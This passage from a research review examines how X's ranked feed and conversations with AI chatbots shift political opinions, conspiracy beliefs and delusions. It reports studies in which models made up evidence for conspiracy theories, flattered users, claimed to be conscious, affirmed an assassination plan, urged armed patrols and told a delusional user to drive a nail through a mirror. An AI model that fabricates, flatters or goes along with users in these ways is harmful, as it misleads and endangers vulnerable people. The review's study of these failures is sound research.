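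People then followed some of the accounts they came across. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase in activist accounts that participants followed came entirely from conservative activists.

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so accounts followed while using the ranked feed would still affect what the person saw after switching back. Gauthier and colleagues checked what each participant's chronological feed would contain at the end of the experiment. It would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had been on the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. People who started on the ranked feed and switched it off kept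 following much the same accounts as before.

This shift could have happened without anyone at X intending it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the software promoted whatever held people's attention, which in that setting happened to be more conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues mention earlier research that found Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

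### What a null result can hide

The two starting groups show why an experiment that switches a system off can miss an effect the system has already had. Suppose the ranked feed shifts a new user's opinions by 0.12 standard deviations within a few weeks, and the accounts the user now follows sustain that shift. People who used the ranked feed before the experiment have already shifted, so if researchers switch half of them to a chronological feed, both halves stay at 0.12 and the difference is zero. If researchers instead start with people who have never used the ranked feed and switch half of them to it, only that half shifts, and the difference is 0.12.

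The results of both experiments would be correct for what each tested. Removing an influence from someone's feed shows whether its effect fades, but not whether it had an effect to begin with.

The table fits this explanation. The figures are similar for everyone who had used the ranked feed before or during the experiment, and lower for those who started on the chronological feed and stayed there. But the researchers did not assign people to their starting feeds. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college education and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could have affected both which feed people chose and how they reacted to a new one.

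The experiment also did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, which would have tested directly whether the change lasts. It is unclear how much the researchers expected the result. PsyPost reports that they suspected beforehand that a first exposure leaves a permanent mark, while University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) calls the asymmetry "very surprising at first." The evidence about whom people followed makes the explanation plausible either way, but the explanation would be stronger if the researchers had predicted the asymmetry.

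The same explanation could account for the Meta result, since the ranked feed was the default on Facebook and Instagram, and people kept their friends and the pages they followed when the experiment removed it. Experiments in which people left Facebook give this some support. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving during the 2020 election slightly reduced reported votes for Trump, though that result narrowly missed the standard the researchers had set in advance. But the Meta result would also be expected if Facebook's ranking had never affected anyone's opinions. A 2023 experiment on X can't show which explanation is right.

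Experiments that switch ranking on or off for individual users also miss any effect ranking has on the posts themselves. Clementson (*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, 2026) argues that people learn from ranking what kind of message spreads, which gradually changes what everyone has available to read. If activists write angrier posts because these do well in the ranked feed, their followers on the chronological feed will see them too. Comparing the two groups would then understate the effect of ranking.

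### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed how people felt about the other party by altering their exposure to one kind of post. Neither the Meta experiments nor Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had changed those feelings. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension that reordered their ranked feed. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence, and flagged posts that had at least four of the eight. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

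After three days without any changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. A week later, people who had seen fewer flagged posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

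Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the uncertainty ranges only narrowly exclude zero. Participants also reported changes in anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterward. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted longer.

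*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a much longer experiment. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. The changes included promoting posts that might appeal to both parties and adding reliable news. On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, the outcome closest to radicalization that these experiments measured. The experiment changed feeds through a browser extension that didn't work on phones, so many participants probably still saw plenty of ordinary feeds.

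### Opinions moved, party loyalty did not

Party loyalty did not change in the X experiment, perhaps because it is hard to influence in this way. A lifelong Democrat can change her mind about Ukraine with little effect on the rest of her life, but changing parties may put her at odds with her friends, her family and her own past votes.

The other explanation is that seven weeks is too short. The University of St. Gallen's summary suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. The same may be true of values. Bardi and colleagues' review found meaningful changes in values after nine months, and none of the feed experiments lasted that long.

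There is some evidence against the idea that small changes add up until they alter a person's identity. In the table, people who used the ranked feed before the experiment were about as conservative as those who had used it for only seven weeks. If opinions had kept moving at the same rate, the longer-term users should have been further to the right. Six months of altered feeds in Stray and colleagues' experiment also had no larger effect than one week in Piccardi and colleagues'. Both comparisons are weak, because the groups in the first had chosen different feeds and the experiments in the second changed the feed in different ways. Resistance better explains the first few months, but no experiment has tested what happens over years.

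Party loyalty is also an imperfect measure of values. Someone can remain a Republican for 20 years while both the party and his values change a great deal. The opinions that changed on X don't have to reflect new values either. Someone who decides that the investigations of Trump violate the rule of law may value the rule of law as much as before. To find out whether the feed changes values, researchers would have to measure them before switching it on and again a year or more later.

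## Whether talking to an AI changes settled beliefs, 2024 to 2026

The feed experiments changed which posts people saw. Since 2024, researchers have also run experiments in which people argue with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The researchers assign people to conversations at random, so self-selection can't explain the results.

### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory

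*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports paid surveys in which Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, about a conspiracy theory they believed. Each person first described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them. The model condensed the description into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers left out anyone who rated it below 50.

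They then gave the model the person's reasons and rating and told it to persuade the person that the theory was false. In three rounds totaling about eight minutes, the person raised objections and the model answered them, often with hundreds of words of evidence and ordinary explanations for the same events. Afterward the person rated the same sentence again. One participant wrote that this was the first response about the Illuminati that had made "real, logical, sense." A control group talked with the model about firefighters, American medicine, or whether cats are better than dogs.

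In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had argued with the AI about their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Both are drops of about a fifth from the starting level. The researchers asked people in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded.

The result surprised researchers because many psychologists thought conspiracy theories met a psychological need, such as for control, certainty or a feeling of uniqueness. On that view, people who want to believe something should be able to find a reason to dismiss the evidence against it. Thomas Costello, who led the research, said he was "quite surprised at first," according to Neuroscience News, but became less skeptical when he read how detailed the model's answers were. He and his colleagues think earlier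 attempts at correction failed because they focused on a theory in general and never addressed the evidence that convinced a particular believer.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that facts can't move believers, but weaker evidence that psychological needs play no part. Only 27% of the people who argued with the model in the first experiment ended up below 50 on the belief scale, so most still leaned towards their theory. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points relative to the control group (uncertainty range 0.3 to 11.4). The participants were also ordinary survey-takers, and Costello and colleagues don't know whether the method would work on people active in conspiracy groups, who have more to lose by changing their minds.

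*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which include 2,044 believers with complete ratings instead of the 2,190 first reported. The corrected data still show a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, but the more exact figures given here come from the original analysis. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

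Related experiments suggest that these conversations change beliefs mainly through the evidence they present. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people that tested eight versions of the conversation, most of which worked about equally well. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human, so its success doesn't seem to depend on special respect for machines.

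Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking to an AI reduced their confidence in those claims, but arguments tailored to people's values worked no better than arguments tailored to the information they relied on.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on newer theories. An earlier version reports on 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The conversations reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations, and two months later the people who had taken part in them were about half as likely as the others to believe new conspiracy theories.

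### Arguing people into one

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can talk people into a false belief as well as out of one. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In all but one version of the experiment, the model was free to lie.

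| Model | Average change when told to argue for the theory | Average change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, models raised belief about as well as they lowered it. One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spraying "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior. GPT-4o, with its normal safeguards, agreed with this theory and made up evidence for it. The participant first replied that the spraying seemed to affect more than behavior, and later that people had to stand up to those in power. By the end of the conversation, the participant was 99% confident. A second conversation corrected the false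 claims, explaining for example that the trails are contrails, ordinary condensation left by aircraft, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

This participant moved much further than most. In the first experiment, only 7% of people moved 40 points or more towards a theory when the model argued for it, while 16% moved that far away when it argued against it. Lies seem to have made many people believe slightly more, while evidence led a smaller number to give up most of their belief.

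Correction also worked for the others. In the first experiment it reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. But the correction came straight after the lies, and the researchers told people that the model had misled them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never hear a correction. Because the researchers corrected everyone before anyone left, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

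The 13.6-point increase is 1.19 standard deviations, but one standard deviation was only about 11 points because the experiment admitted only people who were unsure, and their ratings varied little to begin with. This makes it misleading to compare the result with the effect Gauthier and colleagues found for X's ranked feed, which was about a tenth as large in standard deviations. The participants also had no settled belief for the model to overturn. The experiment shows that a model can persuade someone who is undecided, which may be enough to start them toward a new belief but is easier than changing a convinced skeptic's mind.

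Developers can make this kind of persuasion harder. Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the increase in belief by about two thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. The model could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. When researchers told GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, to argue for the theory, it argued against it in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points.

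People were also more cautious in public than in private. Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for it, that share rose by at most nine points with any model, and no increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. The posts were only an exercise, but the result matters for a movement like QAnon, which depended on followers publishing what they thought they had found.

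### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, which argued for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Their agreement typically ended up 9.4 points higher than that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

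The researchers varied the models, their training, their instructions and what they knew about the person.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, with different training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, on open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
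| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The most effective training for persuasion used a second model, trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not be enough to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

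The persuasive versions all made many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Some techniques from psychology did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences.

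The claims were also less accurate in the most persuasive settings. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. They also estimated that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

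The inaccuracy was probably a side effect. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 20 supporting facts may run out of true ones, and the false ones are as bad for the listener as deliberate lies.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence that the amount of information matters. It compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in Britain. Fifty-six elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters on the model's methods didn't close the gap, but limiting the model to a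 debater's message length and speed did. Those limits cut the model's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so the claims alone may not explain the advantage. The claims' accuracy seems to have mattered little. People who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

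### Votes, petitions and donations

Changing someone's opinion of a railway policy is easier than changing their vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

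Chatbots shifted participants in the United States by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Lin and colleagues say the effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots had more effect on people who had opposed the candidate, and that talking about facts worked better than talking about personality. But the participants knew the model would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to a real campaign.

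A chatbot might change people's beliefs less if they know or suspect who is behind it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

Models can also move people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between the AI's effect on attitudes and its effect on behavior, which fits the distinction between cognitive and behavioral radicalization.

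In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers whose company had raised money for the charity for years. Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are minor acts, so neither result is much evidence of whether a model could get someone to leave home or attack a stranger.

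### How long the effects last

| Study | Outcome | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on British policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Ratings of candidates | Weeks | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
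| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The fourth row comes from the longest follow-up so far. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

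The effect on conspiracy beliefs may have lasted better because it concerned a question of fact. Someone who learns why a tower collapsed still knows it two months later, whereas someone who changes his mind about immigration will hear new arguments about it every week. Nobody measured the effect on conspiracy beliefs at ten months, so it is also possible that it had faded by then.

The 1.9 points that remained after one conversation of about 14 minutes is a small change, but people who use chatbots talk to them repeatedly. If the effects added up, ten such conversations could leave a change of nearly 20 points. Later conversations could also add almost nothing, as seemed to happen with X's feed. No experiment of this kind has tested repeated conversations over months.

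### Whether any of this is a change in values

These experiments measured factual beliefs, opinions on policies and candidates, and a few actions that took little effort. None measured people's values the way Bardi and colleagues did with police recruits and migrants. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment that came closer, in which AI advice changed people's moral stance, but people can change their judgment about a dilemma without changing their values.

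The models persuaded people mainly by supplying information. This also suggests that people's values did not change, since information usually changes what people believe about how to get what they already want. In the donation experiment, for example, the researchers told the model to give people concrete facts about what their money would achieve.

New beliefs can change what people do as much as new values would. This seems to have happened with the Islamic State recruits who were first motivated by compassion for Syrian civilians. A model that persuaded someone of a false claim could therefore do serious harm without changing their values.

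All the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most were paid. Outside an experiment, someone who dislikes what a chatbot is saying can close the window. The British participants in the 2025 study could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but they averaged seven, so many apparently found the conversation interesting. Still, someone who enjoys arguing about politics for nine minutes in a survey may not start such an argument at home.

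### Personal data and personal attention

Personal information added only 0.4 points in the 2025 study, which seems at odds with how much Islamic State's recruiters depended on getting to know each target. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) write in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that most scholars accept that tailoring a message to its audience makes it more persuasive, though others dispute this. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

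In the 2025 study, personal data meant the person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age, gender and party. The data probably added little because people in conversation soon reveal what matters for the argument. Models without the data could still answer each objection as it came up. The comparison therefore shows only that a profile adds little when the model can already respond to the person. Such responses may partly explain why conversations persuade more than written messages, though Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

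Faisal and the other Islamic State recruiters who befriended Alex knew a lot about her, but they probably had power over her because she would miss them. Knowing her age, religion and favorite chocolate would not by itself give someone that power.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, the humans who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But these persuaders were strangers who had about 15 minutes, and the researchers say that someone the listener already knows and trusts might do better. Because participants didn't expect to hear from their partners again, the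 experiment also can't show what people would come to believe to avoid losing a friend.

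## Chatbots and users with extreme or delusional beliefs, 2021 to 2026

On December 2, 2021, a lonely 19-year-old named Jaswant Singh Chail joined Replika, an app on which people create artificial companions. He called his companion Sarai. Three days later he told it he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On Christmas morning, a police officer found him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He received a nine-year sentence, as Melley (2023) reported in *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*.

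When Chail wrote to the chatbot, Sarai, that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "that's very wise" and expressed confidence that he could do it, according to The Journal (2023). When he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, it answered no. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai.

But *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) shows that Chail had decided to kill the Queen long before he used the app. He told a psychiatrist that he formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He applied for police and military jobs that spring, partly to get close to the royal family, and bought the crossbow on November 9, more than three weeks before he created Sarai. The judge found that Chail became psychotic between September and Christmas, and that he had the idea of killing the Queen before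 he became ill.

However, Sarai also told Chail on December 11 that his purpose was to live. He later told the police that he had remembered this in the castle grounds and walked up to the officer because of it. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail gave up the plan.

Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic both thought the chatbot might have strengthened his resolve. His case therefore resembles that of Elton Simpson, the Garland gunman, who also wanted to fight before the online encouragement began. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a report by Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), instead says that Chail's fantasy grew through the chatbot's affirmation into a belief that the killing would be moral. The dates in the court record make this account hard to accept.

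GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has called Chail's the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone to radicalize towards political violence, though it mentions a French case that may be similar. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, has warned of "terrorist chatbots," models built to radicalize users. According to Dukić and colleagues, he suggested in his report on 2023 that ordinary chatbots might be the greater risk, since far more people use them.

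Only one case is confirmed, but others may have gone unnoticed. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) argues that officials used to looking for extremists on online channels may overlook AI as a place where people radicalize. This explains the lack of known changes of belief better than the lack of known attacks, because police can search an attacker's phone, as they did Chail's. If chatbots had prompted many attacks, more cases would probably have come to light.

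### How a closed-loop conversation might work

A closed-loop conversation is a long exchange between one user and an AI, with nobody else present to object. For example, a man who suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him tells a chatbot about a meeting they held without him, and it agrees that this looks suspicious. Models often agree with users or flatter them, a tendency called sycophancy, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often rate agreement highly.

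The man then describes other incidents, and the chatbot suggests a pattern that connects them, so the theory now contains ideas that did not come from him. He starts to rely on the chatbot because it is available at any hour and will discuss the subject for as long as he wants. He stops mentioning his colleagues to his sister, who thinks he is imagining things, and after that nobody contradicts him.

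The length of a conversation matters because a model bases each reply on the earlier text that fits into its context window, so a premise it has accepted 50 times becomes part of the basis for later replies. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, while some recent models can take in hundreds of times more and also keep notes between conversations. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) argues that the user and the model can adapt to each other until they reach a view that neither began with in full.

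A chatbot's agreement is most misleading to a user who takes it for an independent opinion. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance of a plot, and believes the chatbot is four times as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. His odds are 1 to 4, so one agreement should raise them to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, if he counts it as separate evidence, should raise them to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence and he should still be at 20%. He could end up badly wrong by misjudging the chatbot, even if the rest of his reasoning is sound.

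*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) proposes that delusions linked to chatbots develop in four phases. By the third, the user's beliefs are more fixed, and the user is withdrawing from outside views and confides only in the chatbot. This is close to what Islamic State's recruiters tried to do to Alex, the Sunday school teacher. Unlike a recruiter, though, a sycophantic chatbot isn't steering the user toward a particular belief. It could encourage a man's doubts about an extremist group as readily as his enthusiasm for it.

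### Tests with extremist prompts

Dukić and colleagues tested ten chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Two analysts posed as three types of user: a curious or aggrieved person, a convinced extremist, and an extremist who wanted to act. Each analyst held one conversation of up to ten prompts for every combination of chatbot, topic and user type, for a total of 180 conversations and about 1,800 replies. They scored each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). Replies that clearly reinforced harmful beliefs scored at least 4, which the table counts as high risk.

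| Chatbot | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab.ai) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| LLaMA via MetaAI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 |
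| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya is the chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the far right. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a conversation about crime by migrants in which Arya told the user "Arm your household now" and suggested a patrol of "trusted White men." Arya comes closer than the others to the chatbots Hall warned about, although people who open a Gab app probably already share Gab's politics.

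About one in 30 replies from the nine mainstream chatbots was high risk. The rate was 6% for the three companion chatbots and 2% for the six general-purpose ones. High-risk replies more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than called for violence. The average risk score barely changed as the simulated user became more extreme, from 1.8 with curious or aggrieved users to 1.7 with users who wanted to act.

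Average risk among the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi and Replika account for about half of that rise. In one conversation, Nomi began by rejecting misogynist claims and ended with "I will no longer defend feminism." Claude was the only chatbot that consistently calmed the conversation, and it told the user where such ideas can lead.

Two features of the test probably made the results look worse. The analysts set up the companions' characters to be "edgy," "judgement-free" and loyal, which may explain some of the difference between companions and other chatbots. They also pressed harder when a chatbot showed signs of giving way, so later prompts were often tougher than earlier ones, and risk could have risen even if conversation length made no difference.

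The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has tested 11 chatbots with a benchmark called Elevate. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice explain that a simulated user opens with a message based on research into real extremists and then continues the conversation. Elevate covers the stage at which someone's motivation develops, before the planning for which attackers have allegedly used chatbots. In some scenarios the user seeks information, which a chatbot should sometimes refuse to give in full. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot should respond without making it more ideological.

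People disagree about where venting ends and radicalization begins. Mackenzie Rice, who helped design Elevate, acknowledged this in an interview with Jankowicz (2026) for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* In Elevate, a chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges say it failed. This is a reasonable way to handle disagreement, but a chatbot failed by a bare majority gets the same result as one failed by every judge. Elevate's results therefore partly measure what its judges think a chatbot should tolerate.

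Someone could also directly ask a model to persuade others. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would agree to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalization. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even when nobody tried to bypass its safeguards. A person who wanted a terrorist chatbot might therefore not have needed to build one. Gemini 3 Pro also promoted conspiracy theories effectively in experiments by Costello and colleagues, though people would probably resist a call to violence more.

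### Tests with delusional prompts

Nicholls and colleagues, from the City University of New York and King's College London, tested how five models respond to a user who is losing touch with reality. Over 116 turns of conversation with ChatGPT, one researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

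The researchers then gave each model none, some or all of this conversation, as if the model had taken part in it, followed by a new message from Lee. In one message he proposed to stop taking his medication, and in another to cut off his family. Raters scored each reply for risk and for safety, both from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written it.

| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer history |
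|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk, less safety |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More safety |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | More safety, slightly less risk |

GPT-4o changed the most. It denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no conversation history, but with the full history it described itself as "an emergent mind", and its risk score rose from 0.77 to 2.12. Grok went along with Lee's delusion even with no history. When Lee wrote that his reflection was a separate, hostile being, Grok told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backward. Claude and GPT-5.2 became more protective as the history grew. The safer models often used their relationship with Lee to help him, for instance by taking responsibility for earlier replies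 that had misled him.

GPT-4o was the least warm of the five models and praised Lee only mildly, but it accepted his claims and helped him organize them. This kind of sycophancy is more dangerous than flattery, and it could remain even if a developer removed a model's compliments.

Grok scored well in ISD's test but worst in this one. The two tests used different versions of Grok and covered different subjects. Safeguards against hatred may do little to help a man who is frightened of his mirror, because his messages aren't hateful. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that Grok treated such messages as invitations to write fiction together.

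Nearly all the scores are based on a single reply to each message, though the researchers got similar scores in the few cases they repeated. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes the study for covering only five models, using a loosely controlled script and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The last criticism seems overstated, because Lee's chatbot had claimed to be conscious and several of the test messages were about his relationship with it. Another problem is that the researchers tested the models through a programming interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that studies rarely test the apps and websites people use.

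*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from real conversations between chatbots and 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and claims or suggestions that the chatbot was sentient in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. These statements may have kept people talking, or people who talked for longer may have reached these subjects more often.

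*DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer models parts of these histories and examined their replies. Across four kinds of delusion-linked reply, rates ranged from 12% to 52% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 62% to 85% for Grok 4.20. All the newer models did better than the original chatbots on most measures. However, the researchers had chosen conversations that ended badly, so even the original chatbots might have done better on a second try.

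Longer conversation histories made the replies worse overall. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, and 41% of the time when the history contained 350 more messages. This conflicts with the finding that safer models improve as a conversation grows. Perhaps Lee's story became so strange by the end that a safer model could easily detect the danger, while real conversations give less obvious signs.

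All these tests measure what chatbots write, not what users come to believe. ISD's users were analysts, Elevate's were simulated, Lee was fictional, and the people in the logs never saw the newer models' replies. A mild reply that treats a hateful idea as reasonable might persuade a curious person more than an openly hateful reply, which might put that person off.

### What happened in real conversations

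*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for signs of such changes in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It distinguishes three ways a conversation can distort a person's thinking or behavior, using the example of a proposal to clear a forest. A user could wrongly come to believe that the forest is scrubland. A user who knows the forest's worth could give in to pressure to put economic needs first, against their own values. Or a user could let the AI write a public comment that doesn't express what they think.

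The researchers had Claude rate how far each conversation could lead to such a distortion, and then look for signs that it had.

| Distortion | What creates the potential for it | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of beliefs | The AI confirms false beliefs or makes things up | 0.076% | 0.048% |
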